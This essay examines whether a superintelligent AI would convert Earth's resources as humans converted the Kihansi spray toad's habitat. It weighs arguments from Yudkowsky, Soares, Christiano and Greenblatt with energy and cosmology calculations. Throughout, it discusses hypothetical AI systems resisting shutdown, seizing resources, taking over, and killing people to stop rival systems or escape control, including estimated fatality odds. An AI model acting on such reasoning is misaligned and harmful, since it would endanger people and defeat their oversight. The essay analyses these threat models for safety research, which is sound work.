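# Would powerful AI systems convert the world's resources as humans have converted ecosystems?

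## The question, its terms and the amounts of energy involved

People have turned a large part of the living world to their own uses, mostly without meaning to harm the plants and animals they displaced. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a machine far more capable than humans, with its own goals, would do the same to the whole Earth, including us. Others think the comparison is misleading, or that it is sound but the outcome need not be disastrous. The dispute draws on ecology, physics and economics about as much as on computer science.

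A dam in Tanzania illustrates the kind of harm at issue. The Kihansi spray toad lived in the wild only on a patch of ground that a waterfall's spray kept wet. According to Scientific American, biologists first found it in 1996, just as work began on a hydroelectric dam on the same river. Mtui, Haule and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus*, put its entire habitat at 4,700 square metres, smaller than a football pitch. In 1999 the dam's operators began to divert the water. Accounts of how much they took range from three quarters of the flow, in Mongabay's *Toad on brink of extinction, scientists race to study amphibian* (2005), to 98 percent, in the paper by Mtui and colleagues. The wetlands dried out, and the toad population fell from about 20,000 to below 1,500 by the middle of 2001.

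These accounts don't suggest that anyone wanted to harm the toads. The region badly needed electricity, and the toads depended on the water that would generate it. People tried to undo the harm once they saw it. According to CPSG's *Kihansi Spray Toad*, a page by a conservation planning group, the Tanzanian government and its partners moved about 500 toads to American zoos, and the World Bank paid for an artificial mist system, though nine months passed before it worked. By June 2003 the wild population had recovered to near its old size, but then a fungus killed nearly all of it. Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues (2024), in *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage*, traced that die-off to a newly arrived strain, so the dam alone did not make the toad extinct in the wild. Reintroducing the toad has proved much harder than displacing it. Of 1,000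 captive-bred toads that researchers released in February 2022, 98 percent were dead within six months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that most people bear orangutans no ill will and would rather they thrived, yet people destroy the forest orangutans live in because they want the land for something else. If an AI system surpassed people as far as people surpass orangutans, would it treat the Earth as the dam's operators treated the gorge?

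The toad's story complicates the comparison because the people involved did care, though only a little and rather late. The species still exists because they did. The fear about AI is that a system might care even less.

### Terms

A *superintelligent* system, or superintelligence, is one that exceeds human abilities in every area. An *optimizer* is a system that reliably chooses actions that bring about outcomes that rank higher under its goals. It need not have feelings. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn without anything resembling passion. It plays that way because it is very good at steering games towards winning positions.

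An optimizer pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. At Kihansi, diverting the water was an instrumental goal because the operators used the water only to turn turbines. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources. For example, a hospital and an aluminium smelter have different purposes, but both could use the river's electricity.

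*Resource conversion* means taking matter, energy or land out of its present use and putting it to an agent's own use. *Indifference* means having no preference, for or against, about what happens to some being or place. Under this strict definition, an agent that would give up even one cent to save a population of toads is not indifferent to them. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether AI systems would have even that slight a preference for sparing the beings and places they affect.

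*Sparing Earth* means leaving the planet fit for the life now on it, even if its resources could be used for something else. The *share forgone* is the fraction of all the resources an agent could ever use that it gives up by sparing Earth or its people. *Satiation* is the point beyond which more resources do nothing, or almost nothing, to help an agent meet its goal.

An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. Takeover and conversion can each happen without the other. A system might seize power and leave most of the planet unchanged, or people who keep full control of their machines might use them to convert much of it.

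### Three questions that often run together

Talk of AI "converting the Earth" tends to combine three questions: whether such a system would seek more resources than it has, whether it would take Earth's in particular, and whether people would survive if it did. Answering one does not settle the others.

An AI system could want a great deal of energy and matter and still leave Earth alone. Nearly all the Sun's light misses Earth, and the other planets and the asteroids hold plenty of matter that nothing lives on. So even if resources help with almost any goal, it does not follow that a system would convert Earth. That conclusion also requires a reason to think the system would not stop at unused resources, or would start with those on Earth.

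People could also survive the conversion of most of the planet, much as the spray toad survives in zoos and breeding centres. Yudkowsky, who expects the worst, grants that a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough to keep every human body running if some powerful agent wanted that. Survival of this sort would depend on that wish, and the resulting life might not be one that anyone would choose.

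Even an AI system whose goals required few resources might kill people during a takeover, because people could switch it off. The Kihansi toads are a loose parallel, since an infection, rather than the loss of their habitat, finally killed them after engineers had restored the mist.

### How much energy there is

Arguments about how much AI systems would give up by leaving some resources unconverted depend on a few physical quantities. Energy is the most convenient common measure, since anything an agent does requires some. The watt is a unit for the rate of energy use, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. The terawatt, a trillion watts, is more convenient for whole planets.

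The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules, which is an average of 19.0 terawatts. This total covers only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it excludes food and the firewood that households gather for themselves. Kleidon (2020), in *Empowering the Earth system by technology*, multiplies 100 watts by 7.7 billion people to get about 0.8 terawatts for human bodies. The multiples below use 20 terawatts, a fair round figure for the total with food and gathered firewood included.

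Plants work on a larger scale, though not by as much as one might guess. Land plants take up roughly 123 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and carbohydrate holds about 39 kilojoules for each gram of carbon in it. Together these give the 152 terawatts that appear in Kleidon (2022), in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*. His own model, which works from sunlight and rainfall, gives 224 terawatts. The plants burn about half of what they fix to keep themselves alive, so in the model 112 terawatts remain for everything that eats plants or rots them. The spread between the two gross figures is wide, and the 2020 chapter adds to the confusion by putting photosynthesis over the whole planet, oceans included, at about 220. For present purposes the order of magnitude is enough: the energy that land plants fix is around ten times what people use. (Most of what people use comes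 from fossil fuels, so human consumption is not a tenth of current plant growth.)

Sunlight carries far more power than either. At Earth's distance, it delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc of this light with an area of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, which amounts to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Multiplying the same intensity by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance gives the Sun's total output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

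| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy that human bodies burn | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.04 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Energy that land plants fix (gross) | 1.5 to 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 to 11 |
| Sunlight that the land surface absorbs | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,000 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

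Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. This share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, πR² / 4πd², or (R / 2d)². With Earth's radius R at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance d from the Sun at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky uses the same number, which is correct, though he took it from a chatbot and checked it only roughly. An agent that caught all the Sun's light, for instance with a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the star), would give up that share by letting Earth keep its sunshine.

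Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy. Yudkowsky puts the power needed to run all human bodies at 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. That is a minimum, and ordinary farming needs far more. People cannot digest most of a plant, and livestock burn much of what they eat, so Kleidon estimates that feeding humanity takes about 8 terawatts of photosynthesis. Plants on land turn only about 0.6 percent of the sunlight that the surface absorbs into carbohydrate, so those 8 terawatts require about 1,300 terawatts of light, which is still less than one percent of what Earth intercepts. Sparing Earth would therefore take at least a hundred times as much energy as sparing people, and a writer who argues that AI would do one needs a separate argument for the other.

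Plants capture much less of the sun's energy than solar panels do. With average sunlight of 165 watts per square metre, a square metre of land yields about 1 watt as plant growth and about 33 watts as electricity from a solar panel of 20 percent efficiency. For an optimizer that needs electricity, a forest is a poor use of land, just as the Kihansi waterfall was a poor use of a river for anyone who needed power. But a modest demand for electricity would take little land. Panels covering 550,000 square kilometres, well under one percent of the world's land, would supply the 18 terawatts that Kleidon takes as humanity's present demand, and deserts have many times that much room.

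The tiny fractions above are shares of the Sun's entire output, which no machine would have at the start. A system that had just escaped human control would have only Earth's surface within reach, including its mines, power stations and factories. How long it remained limited to Earth, and what happened to living things during that time, may matter as much as the final ratio.

### The four views and where they part

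Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an optimizer indifferent to people would convert everything it could reach, including Earth, because each additional bit of energy or matter would help it meet its goals a little better. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, both AI safety researchers, have argued that sparing people would take so little of such a system's resources that even very slight concern for them could be enough. The economist Robin Hanson, and the law professor Peter Salib with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argue that a system has a reason to leave people what they own if it gains from dealing with them and the law protects its property as well as theirs. Other critics, whom Yudkowsky sets out to answer, suppose that many AI systems would be satisfied with, say, a few gigawatts of power and stop acquiring more.

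Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, maintain that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky seems plainly correct that size alone gives them no reason to spare Earth, though it reduces the share of resources they would give up by doing so. The accelerationists' claim is a cruder version of Christiano and Greenblatt's argument that sparing Earth would take only a small share of the available resources, and the two are often confused. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument also requires AI systems to have some concern for humans, and whether they would depends on how they acquire their goals.

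The four camps read the human record differently. Some think it shows what capable agents do to whatever is in their way, while others point to the parks, the protected species and the sprinklers in the Kihansi Gorge. The camps also disagree about how far energy use on a single planet can grow before the heat it gives off stops the growth, and whether that would happen soon enough to help living things. They disagree about competition too. An agent without rivals can leave a resource untouched forever, but if it has rivals, they may take whatever it leaves.

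No AI system that exists today could take the planet's resources away from people, so nobody has observed this behaviour. The evidence is all indirect and comes from human history, physics and economics, tests of far weaker systems, and reasoning about how an agent with given goals would act. Any of this evidence may not apply to powerful AI systems. For example, humans evolved among other animals and have some fondness for them, which a machine might not share, and engineers can still switch off the AI systems they now study.

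## The case that an indifferent optimizer would convert everything it can reach

The argument that an AI system would convert the Earth is short, and it does not require the system to be hostile or to malfunction. It runs like this:

1. More energy and matter help an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. Earth has plenty of both in usable form, and a system built here would find them close at hand.
3. The system has no preference for leaving them as they are.
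4. So it uses them.

The operators of the Kihansi dam thought about the river in much the same way, at least until someone noticed the toads that depended on it. Defenders of the argument have focused mainly on showing that resources help with almost any goal.

### From a chess robot to the digits of pi

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an influential early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagines a robot with a seemingly harmless goal, winning at chess, and supposes that it takes whatever actions will win it the most games. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computers would let it search more moves, so it has a reason to break into other people's. Omohundro concludes that, without special precautions, such a robot will try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

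In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, Omohundro said he didn't care what the system's goal was, or whether engineers had built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do work. He calls the tendencies he predicts "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He offers this claim about default behavior as a reason to design AI systems carefully.

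Omohundro's argument also depends on advanced systems pursuing goals this single-mindedly. He expects them to because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved as if it were maximizing a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Bostrom (2012) objects in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them.

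Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but do it to stay out of trouble. He restated the argument as two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. *Instrumental convergence* holds that many different final goals would lead to the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. If both are true, we can't rely on intelligence to make a machine kind, or on a harmless-sounding goal to keep its behaviour modest.

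People often want far more than they need because wealth brings status, friends and influence. Bostrom thinks a machine without these social motives would still keep gathering resources after it had enough computers to run on. With good enough technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Getting more would also take little effort, since a single probe that copied itself could in time settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources elsewhere to protect that planet better.

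That last example shows that an agent can strongly want more resources without endangering Earth, because this one takes them from the rest of the universe for the sake of its home planet. Bostrom adds that without efficient technology, an agent may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth, and that rivals may already have claimed whatever it could reach. He says we do not fully understand the effect of other powerful agents. His case is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rival.

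In their 2025 book and its accompanying material, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against the hope that a machine would find people useful for its own purposes. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to the book, considers an AI system that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make many wheels, but the system could arrange the atoms in a human body more symmetrically and build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. Even if it prized human symmetry in particular, it would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs did something similar to hens. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same argument to systems that value truth or beauty, and conclude that a system would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well.

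This argument seems right for a system that pursues its goal as far as possible, but it is weaker for one that would settle for a fairly symmetrical world.

### A model with regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their world consists of *n* regions, each of which is in some state at each moment. An agent has a pool of resources and divides it among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. When the agent has finished, its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

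U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the plan that makes this sum as large as possible. Suppose people live in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if U_h is the same number whatever happens there. It then acts in *h* only to increase the terms for other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without taking anything from *h*. If there is a cheap lunch in *h* that the agent can carry out with resources it isn't using elsewhere, and the resources gained would let it do better than *u*, then every best plan takes resources from *h*. This is because a plan that leaves *h* alone scores at most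 *u* in the other regions, while a plan that draws on *h* can score more. The two plans tie within *h* because the agent does not care what happens there.

They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells that hold a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose there are two regions of four cells. The agent values the first, where every cell holds a 0, and is indifferent to the second, where people live. Using only its own region, it must burn two cells to change the other two, so it ends with two 1s, and *u* is 2. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it can change all four of its own and end with four 1s, so it burns them.

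The general theorem proves only that every best plan takes *something* from *h*, and a single solar panel in a desert would be enough to satisfy it. The Bit Universe agent takes nearly everything from *h* because its own region always has another 0 to change. Total conversion therefore also depends on the agent still wanting more when the supplies run out.

A further theorem covers agents that care about *h* somewhat. Let Δ be the largest difference that any change in *h* could make to the agent's utility. The agent still takes resources from *h* if doing so gains it more than Δ elsewhere. In the small example above, burning the people's cells gains the agent 2, so it would burn them if it valued an undisturbed *h* at 1 but leave them alone if it valued an undisturbed *h* at 3.

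The agent would also have to care about the right thing. When a Bit Universe agent gives some weight to 1s in the people's region, it changes many of their cells to 1 and burns nearly all the rest, which doesn't help people who wanted their cells left as they were. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a powerful system with its own reasons for taking an interest in us would treat us about as badly as an indifferent one.

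All this rests on strong assumptions. The agent finds the best possible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it knows everything. They grant that a real system would rely on shortcuts and might never find the plan that strips a region. The agent in the model judges a plan only by how the world ends up, regardless of the methods used, and extra resources never harm it. The regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. The model treats people as part of the environment and does not separately represent how they might bargain or fight back.

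The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks such assumptions weaken the result. He argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that because instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a wide range of goals and situations, a proof about one rather special kind of situation can give it only limited support. Thorstad examines this model among others in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and by Tarsney's account finds that the formal arguments do not prove what their makers claim. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random, and finds that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. According to Tarsney, though, Gallow does not think that agents in general would seek power.

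Tarsney's model allows an agent to rank outcomes in any order. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents tend to seek power, where power includes resources. But he also proves that in many situations nobody could rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable if the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares have such an agent in mind, so Tarsney's proof does little to weaken their argument, but it is a good reason not to apply that argument to weaker systems.

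### Why the size of space is not enough

The physicist Frank Tipler, among others, has argued that resources are so abundant in the universe that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, although it may well be easier to run computers in space and collect sunlight near the asteroids, an agent that does so can strip Earth as well. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one has to show that it would use up more in taking Earth's resources than it gained. This is hard to believe, because people already extract those resources at a profit with much poorer technology.

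A builder with a limited number of machines might still have to choose where to send them, and should pick the places where they would gain the most. The theorem allows for this because it covers only cheap lunches that the agent can obtain with idle resources. But a shortage of machines would not protect Earth for long if the machines could build more of themselves, and it would not protect Earth at the start, because a system built on Earth has to begin with the resources here.

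Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the agent could also destroy life on Earth without touching the planet, by surrounding the Sun with collectors, which would freeze the biosphere. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, adds that fast-growing industry on Earth could give off enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable within months.

Yudkowsky's best-known answer to the point about space compares sunlight with money. By sparing Earth, a system would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion, is $77.18. He argues that Arnault would not give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion, and that a system likewise would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its sunlight.

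Many readers took this as a claim about how generous rich people are. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant only that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. He was not suggesting that Arnault had never done any good, and he agreed that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted one. Giving the money away at random would not help much either, because Arnault would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

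The comparison succeeds if read narrowly. But it is not evidence that an AI would lack a motive to spare Earth, and if the AI had any such motive, the small size of the sum would count against Yudkowsky's argument.

### How much energy living things hold

Soares goes further and claims that the living world is worth taking as fuel. Animals eat plants and each other for energy, he says, and a machine could use that energy too. He said that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times the energy that the same area collects from a day of sunlight, though he was quoting from memory and warned that he had not done the calculation for years. His paper with Benson-Tilsen has the same ratio. It puts the energy in living matter at around 10⁸ joules for an average square metre of land, and the sunlight at around 10⁷ joules a day.

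It's easy to check the total. All living matter contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams. If we treat it all as carbohydrate, at 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, the energy comes to

5.5 × 10¹⁷ g × 3.9 × 10⁴ J/g ≈ 2.1 × 10²² J.

Earth reflects some 30 percent of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. A day has 86,400 seconds, and in that time the planet takes in

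1.2 × 10¹⁷ W × 86,400 s ≈ 1.0 × 10²² J.

All the living matter on Earth therefore holds about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days.

Soares's figure of ten days is about right for the sunlight that land absorbs. Land absorbs only 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, because most of the sunlight that Earth absorbs goes into the oceans and the air. At that rate, matching the energy in living things, most of which are on land, would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days. The two-day figure is shorter mainly because it also counts sunlight absorbed by the oceans and the air.

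| Supply of energy | Time it takes to match all living matter |
|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2025 | 35 years |
| Sunlight that the land surface absorbs | 12 days |
| Sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs | 2 days |
| Output of the Sun | 0.00006 seconds |

So the value of this fuel depends on when the system gets to it. Thirty-five years' worth of energy would be a large store for a system that had just taken over an economy like ours, though the fuel is wet and scattered and would take a lot of work to gather. It would be worth almost nothing to a system that already had collectors around the Sun.

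The argument still holds if the system is completely indifferent, because such a system would pursue even a small gain. Soares thinks even a short head start would be worthwhile, since the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach and launching probes sooner would let a system reach a few more of them. In reply, Paul Christiano accepted that burning the biosphere could let a system develop slightly faster, but he called this a rounding error compared with the time it would lose by keeping the planet fit for people while it built its industry.

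The calculation does change which motive we should take seriously. A system can burn a forest only once, but sunlight keeps coming, and each year Earth absorbs about 180 times as much energy as all its living things contain. A system that needed energy would therefore have reason to take the ground that living things occupy and the light that falls on it, much as the dam's operators wanted the river, not the toads. Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else" is misleading in a similar way. All human bodies together make up less than one part in ten trillion of Earth's mass, so hardly any project would need our atoms in particular.

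### The fear of a rival

Soares gives another reason to expect an indifferent system to kill people, one that does not depend on energy or matter. If people have built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals. People alone might not be able to threaten the first system, but a second one could. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this, particularly as they would be trying to evade surveillance. MIRI makes the same argument in its essay, and Bostrom says that even a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself.

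This gives a system a motive to act against people specifically, which the argument from resources does not. The strength of that motive depends on how many resources it would take to make people harmless without killing them. Christiano thinks a powerful system could do that with far less than a trillionth of its resources, though he takes the danger more seriously for a weak system in the middle of a takeover. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. People would also need chip factories and a lot of electricity to build a superintelligence, and a system in control of the world could deny them both without killing anyone.

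However strong this motive is, it doesn't extend to the rest of nature, because plants and animals can't build a rival system. If a system killed people to keep them from building a rival and had no use for Earth's resources, much of the living world might survive.

### What requires complete indifference

Soares explicitly describes a system that is truly indifferent to people and other sentient life. Such a system would take anything that brought it a net gain, whether that was a whole galaxy, two days' worth of sunlight, or the last 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, because it has nothing to weigh against the gain. It would kill people if that took even slightly fewer resources than guarding them. It might trade with them, but only while trade brought in more than force would.

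None of this applies to a system with even a slight preference for leaving Earth alone. Such a system has to weigh the gain from converting Earth against the strength of that preference, as in the theorem with Δ, so the size of each matters a great deal. Early in a takeover, when Earth is all the system has, the gain could outweigh a weak preference. Later, the gain might be too small to outweigh the same preference.

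The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether real systems would be completely indifferent. Bostrom claims that a very intelligent machine *could* have almost any goal, and he leaves open which goals a particular way of building one would produce. Yudkowsky suspects that today's training methods would give a system perhaps a hundred messy wants, at least one of which it could always serve better with more energy. If he is right, one of those wants might concern people. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to replace us with an improved imitation that suited its tastes better, and he doesn't count that as survival. He thinks that getting a system to care about people themselves, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether. Christiano answers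 that he knows of no plausible account of how such minds would form that could make anyone confident they wouldn't care about people at all.

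## The case that sparing Earth would cost so little that slight concern is enough

Paul Christiano doesn't dispute that a completely indifferent system would kill people for a small gain, but he complains that Soares never says how small. In his reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain a powerful AI system between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Even a faint preference for sparing people would outweigh a gain that small, so he thinks the argument should be about whether the system would have such a preference.

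He applies the smaller figure to humanity to give a sense of scale. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. He says most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about. They would even spend that much on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The larger figure, one part in a billion, is $100,000 a year, which is still the budget of a very small charity.

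The comparison with humanity slightly overstates the case. Humanity is eight billion people with different tastes, and one of them can easily spend $100 on a cause that everyone else ignores. A single AI system would need to have the preference itself. Christiano expects most minds to have a messy collection of preferences instead of one goal, which would make a system somewhat more like a crowd, but that is a guess about how such minds form.

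Christiano also points out that if a system gains almost nothing by killing people, a faint preference either way is enough to determine whether it spares them or kills them.

### What a delay would cost

Sparing people would mainly delay a system, because keeping the planet livable would require it to build its industry more slowly than it could. Christiano guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

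A month matters even to a system that can wait forever, because galaxies keep passing out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how fast. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, light that left Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years, a region that holds about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of waiting takes about one light year off that radius. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost in a year is

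3 × (1 light year) / (16.5 × 10⁹ light years) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is an average of three galaxies a year. A month costs a twelfth as much, or one part in 60 billion. The table sets these losses beside the same share of $100 trillion, the yearly income for humanity that Christiano's comparison implies.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Same share of humanity's yearly income |
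|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 44 trillion | $2 |
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | $55 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 |

Christiano's range of one part in a trillion to one part in a billion therefore matches a delay of between two days and five years. His own guess of a month is well within those limits.

No spacecraft could travel at the speed of light, but this hardly changes the result. For a craft that maintains a fixed fraction of light speed, the reachable radius and the yearly loss both shrink by that fraction, so their ratio stays the same. Ord finds that the proportions hold down to about 2 percent of light speed.

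The speed of industrial growth matters more. Christiano says that on MIRI's views the delay would be closer to hours or days than months, because Soares and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to develop so quickly. He finds those views implausible, but anyone who holds them should expect sparing people to take an even smaller share of the system's resources than he expects.

In absolute terms, the loss from delay is enormous. Ord puts the number of stars in the reachable region at between 10²¹ and 10²³, so a month's delay puts at least 17 billion of them out of reach. Leaving Earth its sunlight gives up less than a billionth of the output of one star. A system could abandon the entire Solar System forever and lose no more than it would by starting a fraction of a millisecond late. So for any system that aims to settle other galaxies, the sunlight in Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault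 is a negligible part of what it would lose by sparing Earth. If Arnault's $170 billion stood for everything such a system could ever reach, a month's delay would cost $2.83 and a year's delay $34.

These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if that model is wrong. Waiting would also lose the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. But Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, so the loss would be negligible for a system that could release much of the energy in the rest.

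Ord, writing about a civilization's prospects in general, concluded that there was no real hurry to set out. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI system could reason the same way, and might then have reasons to wait that were unrelated to us.

A delay would matter much more to an impatient system. The calculation above treats a star reached in ten billion years as worth as much as a star reached today. If the system instead valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the total value, 50 million times as much as in that calculation. Even a discount of 0.0012 percent a year would make the loss from a month's delay one part in a million.

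Greenblatt lists impatience among the exceptions to his argument, but says an impatient system would also care less about taking over and be more willing to accept a deal from people. That seems right for a very impatient system, but one that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would lose only about a tenth of what it wanted by spending ten years on a takeover. Mild impatience could therefore greatly increase what a system gives up by sparing people while barely weakening its motive to take over.

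### Earth, human bodies and uploaded minds

So far "sparing" has meant keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive. Greenblatt separates this from two other possibilities. Preserving Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic environmental damage, would take more resources than keeping people alive, though he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the system has. Keeping people physically alive would take less because they could live in a shelter even if the system boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, which he calls keeping humans as "uploads", would take the least, by his estimate perhaps a trillionth of the system's resources or even less.

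All of these shares are tiny, but a system with only slight concern for humans has a reason to choose whichever arrangement satisfies that concern with the fewest resources. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay predicting that humanity will survive without power, its author says that a superintelligence sufficiently intent on saving resources could skip uploading people and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, in which case everyone now alive would die.

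The argument that sparing Earth would take few resources therefore gives more reason to expect something human to survive than to expect Earth to survive as we know it, and it gives the least reason to expect the rest of nature to survive. A system with slight concern for people could keep them alive without keeping forests or spray toads. Those would survive only if the system also cared slightly about them, or cared enough about people to keep what people value.

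The essay is fairly optimistic about how the survivors would live. It assumes that matter would be the only scarce resource for a superintelligence with fully developed technology, which could therefore look after people as well as is physically possible with whatever matter it set aside for them. The amount would still limit how far they could grow and how long their civilization could last. Neither Christiano nor Soares would regard this as a good result. Christiano says he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilization, not just about whether we literally die. Soares concedes that people might get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", but thinks this matters little compared with the loss of everything else.

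### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has used the argument to estimate rough probabilities, all of which assume that an AI takeover has already happened. They are his judgements and aren't based on measurements. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

He first considers deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI systems in charge would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either their own or supplied by someone else. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or in an industrial race with one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

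He then adjusts for two possibilities. The systems might have a large motivation, meaning more than one part in a thousand, which would overcome most of the obstacles. He puts the chance of this at perhaps 30 percent. The systems also might not want rapid industrial growth. After both adjustments, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

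Other causes of death have little to do with resources. A system might want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that he counts it as killing them. It might also kill a great many people during the takeover to make success more likely, particularly if it was not very powerful. The last row of the table assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

| Cause | Deaths on a large scale | Extinction |
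|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| A wish to kill or drastically change people | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% chance |

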